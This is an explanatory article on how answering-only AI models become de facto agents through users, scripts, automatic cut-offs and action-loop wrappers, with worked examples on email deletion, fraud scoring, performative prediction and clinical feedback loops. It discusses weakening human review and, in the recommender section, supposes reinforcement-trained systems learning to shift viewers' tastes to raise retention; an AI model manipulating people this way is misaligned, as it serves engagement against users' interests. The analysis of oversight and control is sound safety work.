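# How users turn question-answering AI models into agents in practice

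## What separates an answering model from an agent

A question-answering model is an AI system that only outputs answers, scores or recommendations. Examples include a route planner, a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and a chat model with no connection to other software. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal and adjusts to their results. Some researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI favour question-answering models because these models cannot act, so a person has to decide what to do with their output. Some people do read the output and then choose, but others do whatever it recommends, or write a few lines of software to do so for them. In those cases, it is hard to say what the model's inability to act still protects against.

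### Oracle, tool and agent

The AI safety literature has two names for systems that only answer questions. One is "oracle", which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition covers only behaviour, so an oracle may still have goals of its own.

The other name, "tool", comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique that Holden Karnofsky posted in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky complained that its members pictured an oracle as either a hostile agent trapped in a box or an agent with a carefully designed wish to be helpful. He thought they had overlooked a simpler possibility, a system with no wishes at all, such as Google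 Maps.

As Karnofsky understood the software, it scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can print that route, send it to a phone, or change the settings to get another. Like any behaviour, this could be described with a utility function (a numerical measure of what a system tries to maximise), but the program does not work by maximising one, so nothing in it would lead it to trick anybody.

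He then described how a tool and an agent each work in two steps. Let D be the data a system already has, P the quantity of interest (short travel time, say) and A an action. Both first use D to calculate which A would maximise P. The tool then displays A, along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well, whereas the agent executes A.

When programmers can separate a system's calculation from what follows it, they can choose what the system does with the result. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its leading candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky expected programmers to have the same choice with an AI far more capable than people, and he expected such an AI to be extremely useful as a tool and much safer than as an agent.

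If the calculation is the same in both, however, a tool is only one instruction away from being an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, written on the institute's behalf, quotes a program that Karnofsky had sketched in an earlier exchange. The program goes through all possible actions, keeps the one with the highest utility and reports it in the last line. Changing "report" to "execute" in that line turns the planner into an agent without altering the rest of the program. A person can get the same result without changing the program at all, by doing whatever it recommends.

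One of Yudkowsky's objections was different: it is hard for an AI to report the reasons for its recommendations. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move would be a search tree of billions of positions. A user who cannot follow the reasons takes the recommendation on faith, so displaying them filters out very little.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky argued that people overlook these cases because they notice the software that interacts with them, while most programs leave the human out because human advice is too expensive or adds too little. He seems right about software in general, but Karnofsky's picture fits the smaller class of programs that people deliberately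 consult, which includes chat models. Near the end, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had tried to describe precisely what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, and had made little progress.

### Three places to claim non-agency

Non-agency means having no goals and taking no actions. Developers and commentators claim it of three different things, and the claims need different evidence.

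Three claims can separate an answering model from an agent. The first is that the trained model has no goals. Evidence for this would have to come from how the model learned and how it behaves under test. The Scientist AI proposal is a plan to secure non-agency at this level with a predictor that only estimates the probability that statements are true. The second claim is that the model's interface outputs only text or numbers, which an engineer can check by looking at what the software connects to. The third is that when the whole system is in use, nothing happens in the world unless a person decides that it should. Checking this requires watching people use the system, because inspecting the model and its connections is not enough.

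Suppose a person gives a chat model a numbered list of 200 emails, with the sender, date and opening line of each, and asks which can be deleted. The model returns the numbers of 140 emails, including email 57, which looks like a shop's advertising but contains the only copy of a warranty.

Three users can get identical output from the same model and act on it differently. A careful user checks the list, recognises the shop, keeps number 57 and deletes the other 139. A hurried user selects all 140 and presses delete. A third has written a script that extracts the numbers from the model's text and sends the mail server a delete command for each.

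With the careful reader, which emails disappear depends on the model's list and on what the reader knows about the mail. With the hurried user or the script, exactly the emails on the list disappear, so any mistake in the list carries over unchecked to the mailbox, as would any systematic slant. The claim about the whole system therefore fails in these two cases, even though the model still has no goals and the interface still outputs only text.

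The hurried user did make a decision when she pressed the key, and she could have looked first. This matters for more than blame, because a person can notice halfway that the selection includes every letter from the bank and stop, while the script will carry on unless its programmer included a check. But she decided to follow the list before reading it, so nobody decided anything about email 57 in particular. How much her remaining power to stop matters depends on how often people in her position use it, which has to be measured.

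The claim about the interface also has a weakness, because a text-only interface can hide activity. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) formalizes this. An ordinary stochastic oracle draws its response from a distribution that depends only on the query q. The response of an "agentic oracle" can also depend on a hidden internal state h and on the state e of an environment, such as a file system, that the oracle can inspect or alter. The caller sees only the response. If a user puts the email question to such a service, it may have changed the mailbox by the time the list arrives. Wang counts an oracle as agentic if it can either pursue a goal autonomously or access an environment.

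Claims about an interface also go out of date. "ChatGPT only produces text" was accurate in 2022 but no longer is. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, traces the changes. ChatGPT consisted solely of a language model at its release in November 2022. It gained web browsing in March 2023 and support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside applications, in June 2025. A model can use the protocol to send an email or book an appointment.

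### Tools or a loop

There is no agreed definition of an agent, so whether the hurried user and her chat model together amount to one depends on the definition used. Darous cites an OECD count of around ten competing definitions, most of which share two ideas.

Some definitions of an agent require tools, meaning software functions that a model can call. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions such as running code or calling other programs. Other definitions require an action loop, in which the model's output leads to an action and the observed result feeds into its next output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, counts a system as an agent only if it repeatedly plans, acts and observes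 the outcome. Many writers require both tools and a loop. Simon Willison, a software developer who collects definitions of the word on his weblog, settled in October 2025 on "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model).

The hurried user's model is not an agent under the tool definition, because it has no tools and she does the deleting herself. It is not an agent under the loop definition either, as long as she asks once and deletes once.

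If she then reports that she has deleted everything on the list but the mailbox is still nearly full, and asks what to delete next, the model can give her a second list. She follows it as she did the first, and then a third. The exchange now includes planning, action, observation and repetition. In a commercial agent, as Reid and colleagues describe it, software called a harness, or wrapper, turns the model's outputs into actions and the results back into inputs. Here the user does that job by hand. Strictly, Reid and colleagues' definition excludes her because it requires the harness to be software, but it is hard to see what the arrangement lacks in substance.

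A "de facto agent" is a question-answering model together with the software or people that carry out its output, when the whole behaves as an agent. Looking for a loop is a better way to identify such cases than listing the model's tools, because the list would omit a person who acts for the model. A system without a loop can still do harm. The script that runs once and deletes 140 emails is a simple workflow rather than an agent because it never observes a result, but the warranty is still lost. The presence or absence of a loop also doesn't show whether a person made the decision.

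The choice of definition also affects what can be counted. Anthropic chose possession of tools partly because its records show individual tool calls but mostly don't show how its customers' systems are designed. A person who copies answers out of a chat window and carries them out generates no tool call, and neither does a script that extracts numbers from ordinary text, so counting tool calls misses both. Anthropic also acknowledges that an agent that looks autonomous in its records may have a human reviewer later in the process whom the company cannot see. A provider's statistics on agents are therefore a poor guide to how many de facto agents exist.

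### Levels of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they leave to the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the user's remaining role. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. The table applies their levels to the mailbox.

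| Level | Role of the user | What happens to the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the sorting and asks for help with particular messages |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the sorting and asks about the user's preferences as it goes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential step, such as emptying the bin |
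| 5 | Observer | The agent deletes on its own; the user can read a log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level as a design decision, since a developer can make even a very capable model ask before every step. One open problem they list for level 4 is how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", where a person approves actions without examining them. They also observe that if a single click is all that separates a level 4 agent from a risky result, its risk is close to that of a level 5 agent.

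The hurried user shows that a model's level of autonomy in use can be far from the level it was designed for. Her chat model waits for questions and leaves every action to her, which puts it nearest to level 1. In practice, she has less influence over the outcome than a level 4 approver who reads one request in ten. Anthropic's description suits her case better, because it treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's style of oversight. The developer of an agent can limit its autonomy by withholding the delete command, but her chat model already lacks that command, and she still deleted emails by acting on its answers.

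Even Karnofsky suggested that operators might gradually give a tool more freedom to collect data by dropping particular steps of human review that had proved to work as intended. If agents will outcompete tools, as Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, commercial pressure also encourages operators to reduce review.

A model's output can lead to action in several ways. In the simplest, a fixed rule triggers an action based on a score, which doesn't require a language model. A wrapper can run a chat model in a loop, or a program can get a predictor's estimate for each available action and take the action with the best one. A person can also turn output into action, either as a user who carries out a chatbot's answers without checking them or as a reviewer who approves by habit, whether at a software prompt or in a government office.

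## Scores that trigger actions without a person

The simplest way to turn a prediction into an action is to have software act on every case where a model's score is above a fixed cut-off. Fraud checks, spam filters and antivirus programs commonly work this way. Nobody signs these decisions, whereas a person usually does when officials use scores to decide on credit or benefits.

### Where the cut-off comes from

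Suppose a predictor estimates the probability p that a card payment is fraudulent, and a shop's software can either block the payment or let it through. Compared with letting it through, blocking a fraudulent payment gains the shop B, and blocking a genuine one costs it C. On average, blocking therefore gains pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

If stopping a fraud saves a shop $95 and turning away a genuine customer loses it $5 of profit, the cut-off for blocking a payment is a fraud probability of 5/(95 + 5) = 0.05. Blocking a payment with a 6% chance of fraud gains the shop 0.06 × 95 − 0.94 × 5 = $1 on average, even though the payment is 94% likely to be genuine. Blocking one with a 4% chance loses $1 on average.

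The same reasoning applies outside payments. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to assign a cost to each possible prediction under each possible truth and choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's rule, under which a doctor treats when the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating look equally good.

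In all these cases the predictor supplies only p. A jeweller whose bank covers most fraud losses might save only $5 by stopping a fraud but lose $95 by turning away a genuine customer. With the same predictor, the jeweller's cut-off would be 0.95, so the jeweller would accept a payment with a 50% chance of being fraudulent, while the shop would block it. A thief who could see the score might use it to decide which stolen card to try. These goals come from B and C, which the operator sets, and are not in the predictor. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* makes the same point about diagnosis, where the user has to supply a cost function in addition to the probability.

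The payments company Stripe sells a fraud-detection service, Radar, that applies such rules on a large scale. Radar decides on each payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, so no person could review the decision first. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* gives the default cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 99. Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more and allows those from 65 to 74, which some businesses can send to a person for review. A business can add a wrongly blocked customer to a list of exceptions, but this doesn't retry the lost payment.

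By Stripe's figures, about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Out of a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and Radar would block about 1,000 genuine ones. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be genuine. That would suit the shop with B = 95 and C = 5 very well, but it would be very bad for the jeweller.

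Stripe now lets businesses express this preference without choosing a number. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* lists three options, "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" and "Maximize revenue", and the choice moves the cut-offs. Another control blocks more payments while fraudsters are attacking a business and returns to normal afterwards. The models still only produce scores, but the whole system acts towards a goal the business chose and adjusts when conditions change. By the definition used here, that makes it an agent, though a very narrow one, since it can do little more than block a payment, allow it or ask for extra authentication.

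### How a recommendation becomes the default

Radar's rule blocks payments automatically from the day a business switches it on. Other products start by recommending an action to a person, and their developers can then reduce that person's part in stages:

| Stage | What the software does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Displays the recommendation | No action |
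| Preselected | Ticks the box in advance and waits for confirmation | No action |
| Applied unless cancelled | Announces the action and a deadline | The action goes ahead |
| Applied | Acts and keeps a record | The action has already happened |

The model can be identical at every stage. The most important change comes when an action that needed someone's attention can go ahead without it.

Google Ads, Google's service for buying advertisements, has used all four arrangements. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads Auto Applied Recommendations*, a guide from about 2021, explains that advertisers could apply, edit or dismiss suggestions, but that new versions of their ads would go live after a 14-day warning. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Consolidates Manage Automatically Applied Recommendations In One Page* (2022) reported bundles of automatic changes with the boxes already ticked. Google's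 *About applying recommendations automatically* describes the final arrangement, in which the software regularly applies categories of changes, though advertisers can still dismiss individual ones from a queue.

The 14-day warning came before the ticked boxes, so the table isn't in chronological order. Google has also limited automatic changes, which can't raise an advertiser's budget. In January 2026, it stopped automatically adding one common type of ad. A later article in Search Engine Land said Google's push for automatic changes seemed to have slowed, and advised readers to keep the feature off.

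Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for companies, moved more steadily from asking for approval to acting automatically, without the two middle stages. After an alert, it inspects files and processes, labels each one malicious, suspicious or clean, and proposes a remedy for the malicious ones. By default, it originally waited for a person's approval. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* states that requests expire after seven days without approval, with the same effect as a rejection. Microsoft made automatic removal the default for new customers in August 2020, and in February 2021 it did the same for existing customers who had signed up for previews. In September 2026, Microsoft removed the separate investigation step, leaving detection and response to run automatically within the antivirus software, as announced in *Automated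 investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026).

*Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a company blog post by israelcohen (2021), gives the reasons for the change of default. Malware could spread while a request waited for approval, and Microsoft had improved the software's accuracy and added a way to undo its actions. Customers with full automation also had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than customers with less. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers chose their own settings, and removals that lapse without approval would lower the count for customers who require it, even if every reviewer had good judgement. The figure also leaves out how many harmless files the software removed. The argument about speed is still good when an infection can spread faster than a person can answer. Being able to undo an action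 also makes mistakes less harmful, which lowers C and so justifies acting on a lower probability.

### Predictions that change their own data

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, but the threshold formula assumes that p stays the same whatever the shop does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions that affect outcomes in this way performative. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that navigation software recommends routes for drivers to take, and that traffic changes when enough of them do.

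Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss (a measure of prediction error) on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed set with D(θ), the data that result when people act on the predictions of model θ. A model's performative risk is its loss on data that it has itself helped to produce:

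PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on case z.

Operators usually respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, fit a new one to the data collected after deployment, deploy that one and repeat. The process has settled when retraining returns the model already in use. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

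They illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose that when a bank predicts a 50% chance of default for a group of borrowers, 70% of them default, and that each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true default rate by a quarter of a point, because the bank charges more interest. The bank retrains its model to predict 70%, charges more, and observes 75%. It then predicts 75% and observes 76.25%. The prediction and the default rate soon both settle near 76.7%.

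Some predictions have lower performative risk than this stable one. If the bank predicted 90%, the true default rate would rise to 80%. The prediction would be ten points too high, but its average squared error would be 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. Defaults are easier to predict in a group where 80% default than in one where 76.7% do, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

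Retraining doesn't always settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts ½ or more, and always 1 if it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so when γ is high, the loss rises steeply away from the best parameters. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio must be below 1. Roughly, people's reactions to the predictions must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. If any of the three requirements fails, there are cases in which retraining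 never settles.

Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation on a real credit data set, in which applicants could alter three of their ten recorded characteristics to look safer. The retrained model settled within a few rounds when applicants could make only small changes, but not when they could make large ones. A formula generated the applicants' reactions, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure how strongly real borrowers react.

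Even if retraining settles on a stable model, that model may not be a good one. Under some further conditions, a stable model must be close to the one with the lowest performative risk. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one, and discusses another where retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk. Performative risk also measures only prediction errors. In the loan example, retraining made the bank's predictions accurate while the default rate rose from 70% to 76.7%.

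### A prognosis that comes true

In medicine, acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome or cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, gives an example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may intervene and prevent it. If it predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

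van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how the second kind of case can look like a success. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then reserves the treatment for patients with the best prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

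Some invented numbers show the effect on the model's measured performance. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died (counting ties as half). Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Policy | Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
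|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC never falls in this situation, where a hospital that used to treat everyone keeps a beneficial treatment only for patients with a good prognosis. The result holds however accurate the model was beforehand. In their simulations, harmful policies of this kind sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. They used no patient records, and their proofs cover only a simple setting with two groups of patients and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one.

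A rising AUC can be good news. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, a rise would mean that the patients it now treats are living longer. The AUC can also fall because a treatment works, as when doctors give an effective preventive drug to high-risk patients. Readers can't interpret the change without knowing what treatment patients received before.

Checking calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, does reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only where treatment makes no difference. But they note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, which is what the AUC measures. Retraining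 would also remove the warning, because the new model would predict 20%, the hospital would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% would survive.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a cycle for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its example, doctors don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient goes without ECMO and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. Even if ECMO improved enough to save them, the data would not show it, because none of them would receive it.

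In their opposite example, a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The hospital might then abandon a model that was saving lives. If the hospital retrained the model without accounting for the treatment, the new version could rate the same patients as safe, and doctors might withhold the treatment that had protected them.

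Both papers rely on models and illustrations, so they don't establish how often these loops harm real patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to an existing practice that resembles their example. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The effect is difficult to measure in hospital records. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) explains that clinicians may modify a recommendation, and that a treatment that agrees with the model may be one they would have chosen anyway. Both groups of researchers prefer trials that randomly assign the model to some teams or hospitals and not to others.

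Stripe has a similar problem, since once it blocks a payment, no one can find out whether the payment was fraudulent. In the talk *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat described adding randomness to the company's live fraud decisions, which gives Stripe a fair measure of a model and unbiased data for training the next one. Stripe still alters the reported score for a small subset of payments for this purpose. This kind of experiment is much easier to justify for payments than for ECMO, because the fraud that occasionally gets through costs only money.

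### Whether this feedback amounts to agency

A hospital that withholds ECMO from patients who score below a cut-off and regularly retrains its model has an action loop. This can make the model look like an agent that steers patients towards the outcomes it predicts, though it may not be one.

I think this conclusion is wrong for the model itself. Changing a model's parameters affects its performative risk by changing both how well the model fits the existing data and what data people's reactions will produce next. Retraining takes only the fit into account. In the loan example, it stopped at a prediction of 76.7%, although 90% would have produced a smaller error, because no step in the training compared the default rates that different predictions would cause. Training therefore never favoured a prediction for its influence on borrowers.

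Training that rewards outcomes favours systems that influence them. A recommender system that predicts clicks learns from records of what people saw and whether they clicked, and its training rewards accurate predictions. In reinforcement learning, the system instead makes recommendations, receives a reward such as minutes watched, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that preceded high rewards. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, as an example of an agent replacing a tool.

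Changing a viewer's tastes does little to raise a reward that counts only the next click. But if the reward includes viewing over the following weeks, training can favour recommendations that make viewers easier to retain, even if no engineer intended this. This possibility follows from the training method, but showing that a particular recommender does it would require evidence about its viewers.

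The distinction is more than a matter of description, because reframing a problem doesn't change what a given training procedure optimises. Perdomo and colleagues note that any case of performative prediction can be reframed as a reinforcement learning problem. In their translation, retraining corresponds to collecting a batch of experience under one policy and then finding the best policy for that fixed batch, which still ignores how the next policy will change the experience.

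Operators can make a predictor more like an agent without using reinforcement learning. Suppose the bank deploys several models in different regions and keeps whichever has the smallest error a year later. This selects for low performative risk, so a model that predicts 90% would beat one that predicts 76.7%. Methods that minimise performative risk directly, which *Outside the Echo Chamber* studies as a remedy for the poor results of retraining, would favour the same exaggeration. This is why some proposals for safe predictors require training that ignores the consequences of predictions. An operator who wants that protection has to apply the same restriction when choosing which trained model to keep.

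## How a program turns a chat model's text into actions

Stripe's software can act on a score because a programmer has already linked each range of scores to an action. A chat model's output is harder to use this way because it could be any text, such as a poem, an apology or a list of emails, and a mail server can't act on any of these. To turn the text into actions, a programmer gives the model a short list of commands and writes a wrapper that carries out the commands the model writes.

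### The action loop

A basic wrapper needs only a few lines, shown here in pseudocode:

```
history = instructions + task
repeat at most 50 times:
    text = model(history)
    command = parse(text)
    if command is FINISH: stop
    if command is valid: result = execute(command)
    else: result = "Error: unknown command"
    history = history + text + result
```

The history is text that begins with the list of commands and the user's task. On each pass, the program sends the whole history to the model, which replies with text, as in any chat. The parser is ordinary code that searches the reply for a command. If it finds a valid one, the program executes it. Otherwise, the program writes an error message to help the model improve its next attempt. The last line adds the model's reply and the result to the history. The model keeps no record of earlier calls, so without this line it would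 have only the original input each time.

Suppose the owner of the mailbox with 200 emails uses this wrapper. The history starts with the instruction `Reply with one command: READ number, DELETE numbers or FINISH message`, followed by her request, `Delete the emails I don't need`, and then the numbered list.

On the first pass, the model returns `READ 57`. The program fetches that email and adds its text to the history: `Spring offers inside! Your two-year warranty is attached. Please keep this email.`

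On the second pass, the model's input includes the warranty. The model returns `DELETE 2, 3, 5, 8` and so on, listing 139 emails and leaving out email 57. The program deletes those 139 emails and adds `139 emails deleted` to the history. On the third pass, the model returns `FINISH Deleted 139 emails. Kept 57, which contains a warranty.` The program shows the owner this message and stops.

The warranty survived only because the model's first command was to read the email. The programmer decides which actions are possible, and the model's text determines which of them happen. A cautious programmer could replace DELETE with a command that moves emails to the bin, or have the program reject any command that covers more than 20 emails.

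Research wrappers work the same way. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes one in which the agent submits each action in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and receives files in return. There the environment ends the session, whereas in the mailbox example the model does. Limiting the number of passes is useful in either case, because failing runs tend to be long. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the median successful run with the same model and wrapper.

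### From ReAct to trained tool use

Yao and colleagues published an early version of this loop, ReAct, in October 2022. A language model alternated between writing a line of reasoning and writing a command, such as a Wikipedia search, and a program inserted the result into the text. The model learned the format from a few worked examples in its instructions, without further training.

In spring 2023, two programmers outside the AI companies built loops that ran with much less supervision. Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and commands for searching the web, writing files and running code. Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI kept a list of tasks. It used one prompt to carry out the first task, another to write new tasks based on the result, and a third to reorder the list. OpenAI had released GPT-4 as a model that returned text, and an ordinary script could make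 it part of an agent.

AI companies then began to train models for this use. In June 2023, OpenAI released models that it had trained to name a function and supply its arguments in JSON, a feature usually called tool calling. This made parsing much more reliable, although the developer's program still had to execute the function. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which lets a company write one connector for its mail service, for example. Users of any compatible chat program can then switch on the connector without writing code.

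### Memory, wake-ups and sub-agents

The basic loop loses its history when it stops. A wrapper with memory saves notes to a file and adds them to the history of later runs. A note such as `Keep all mail from this shop` would protect the next warranty, but a mistaken note would also affect every later run.

Wrappers also need memory within a single run, because the history can outgrow the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. Many wrappers replace older parts of the history with a summary. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared two coding wrappers that do this, Claude Code and OpenCode, with a minimal one that doesn't, mini-SWE-agent. With one of the models tested, 11 of 45 mini-SWE-agent runs on difficult tasks ended because the history had become too long. At most one run with each of the other two wrappers ended this way. Most of the 11 runs were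 on tasks that the other wrappers also failed, so the lack of summaries led to few extra failures.

A scheduled wake-up is a timer that starts the loop, for example every morning at seven. Setting one up takes one line in a computer's scheduler, and users of the open-source agent program OpenClaw can do the same. The model then no longer needs a person to ask it a question, so the program could keep deleting mail after the mailbox's owner has forgotten that it exists.

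A sub-agent is a second loop that the first one starts with a command. Several can work at once, each with its own short history. But a sub-agent receives only what the first loop passes on. If the first loop tells it to delete a shop's advertising but leaves out the owner's wish to keep warranties, email 57 is again at risk of deletion.

In one wrapper that Gringras (2026) tested in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a program split each question into parts, sent them to separate model calls and used a final call to combine the answers. Many of the questions were multiple choice, but the calls that handled the parts rarely received the answer options. The final call did see the options, but it had to choose among them using answers that were usually written without them. This wrapper lowered the average score on four safety benchmarks by 7.3 percentage points.

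### Why early loops failed and later ones work

Auto-GPT's users often found that it repeated steps or lost track of its goal. One reason is that the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the run, a run of N steps succeeds with probability p^N.

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps at which success falls below half |
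|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) instead calculates how long a task can be for a given success rate s. Under the same assumptions, the maximum length is ln s / ln p. Raising p from 95% to 99% might be barely noticeable to someone asking single questions, but it makes the feasible task about five times longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to time. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. The article offers this constant failure rate as a baseline and doesn't claim that real agents follow it exactly.

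Real agents depart from the baseline partly because they can correct mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In its example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing. If every error were immediately fatal, only 5% of runs would survive 100 steps. If errors are not immediately fatal but the agent never corrects them, 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. A 10% chance per step of correcting an error raises that figure to 44%, and a 50% chance raises it to 77%, even though clean runs pick up errors at the same rate.

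An agent can correct an error only if something reveals it. In the mailbox loop, a misspelt command produces an error message at once, but deleting the warranty produces the same confirmation as deleting an advertisement. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied computer tasks of more than 60 steps, where most failures came from poor decisions that, like this one, triggered no error message, and few came from misplaced clicks. The mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% were noticed only at the last step, too late to retry. Small models also miss many simpler errors. In multi-step tests of Qwen3-8B, *ReflectPO* (2026) found errors in 79% to 96% of runs, and the model later recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps.

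The assumption of independence also fails. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built computer tasks by chaining simple subtasks. Agents' success rate fell from 18% on the easiest level, which averaged 5 steps, to 4% on the hardest, which averaged 45. By the formula, an agent that completes 5 steps 18% of the time should complete 45 steps only about once in five million attempts. One likely reason for the gap is that agents handle some kinds of task well and others badly, so their errors cluster in certain tasks and more long runs succeed than the average reliability per step would suggest.

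Other agents do worse than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models, whose average success rate fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones. For one of them, Qwen3 30B, the formula predicted 33% success on long tasks, but the measured rate was 22%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes such gaps to agents persisting in an error once they have made it, but this may be only part of the explanation. For another model, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Those runs had little time to accumulate errors, so the long tasks were probably harder from the start.

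Better models account for much of the progress since 2023. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that the SWE-agent wrapper's success rate on software tasks rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Liu and Han cite a study that tested 35 consecutive releases of one wrapper with the same model and found no significant improvement, though token use nearly doubled.

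Reid and colleagues attribute much of agents' ability to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the results of multi-step tasks, for example by running software tests, and assigns rewards. The method suits programming, where checks are quick and automatic. They describe agents as weaker in law, where checking takes a qualified person, and in long-range planning. Training also has to include the right examples. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, further training on flawless runs raised one model's success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its rate of recovery from errors at 0.35%. Training on examples of recovery did improve that rate.

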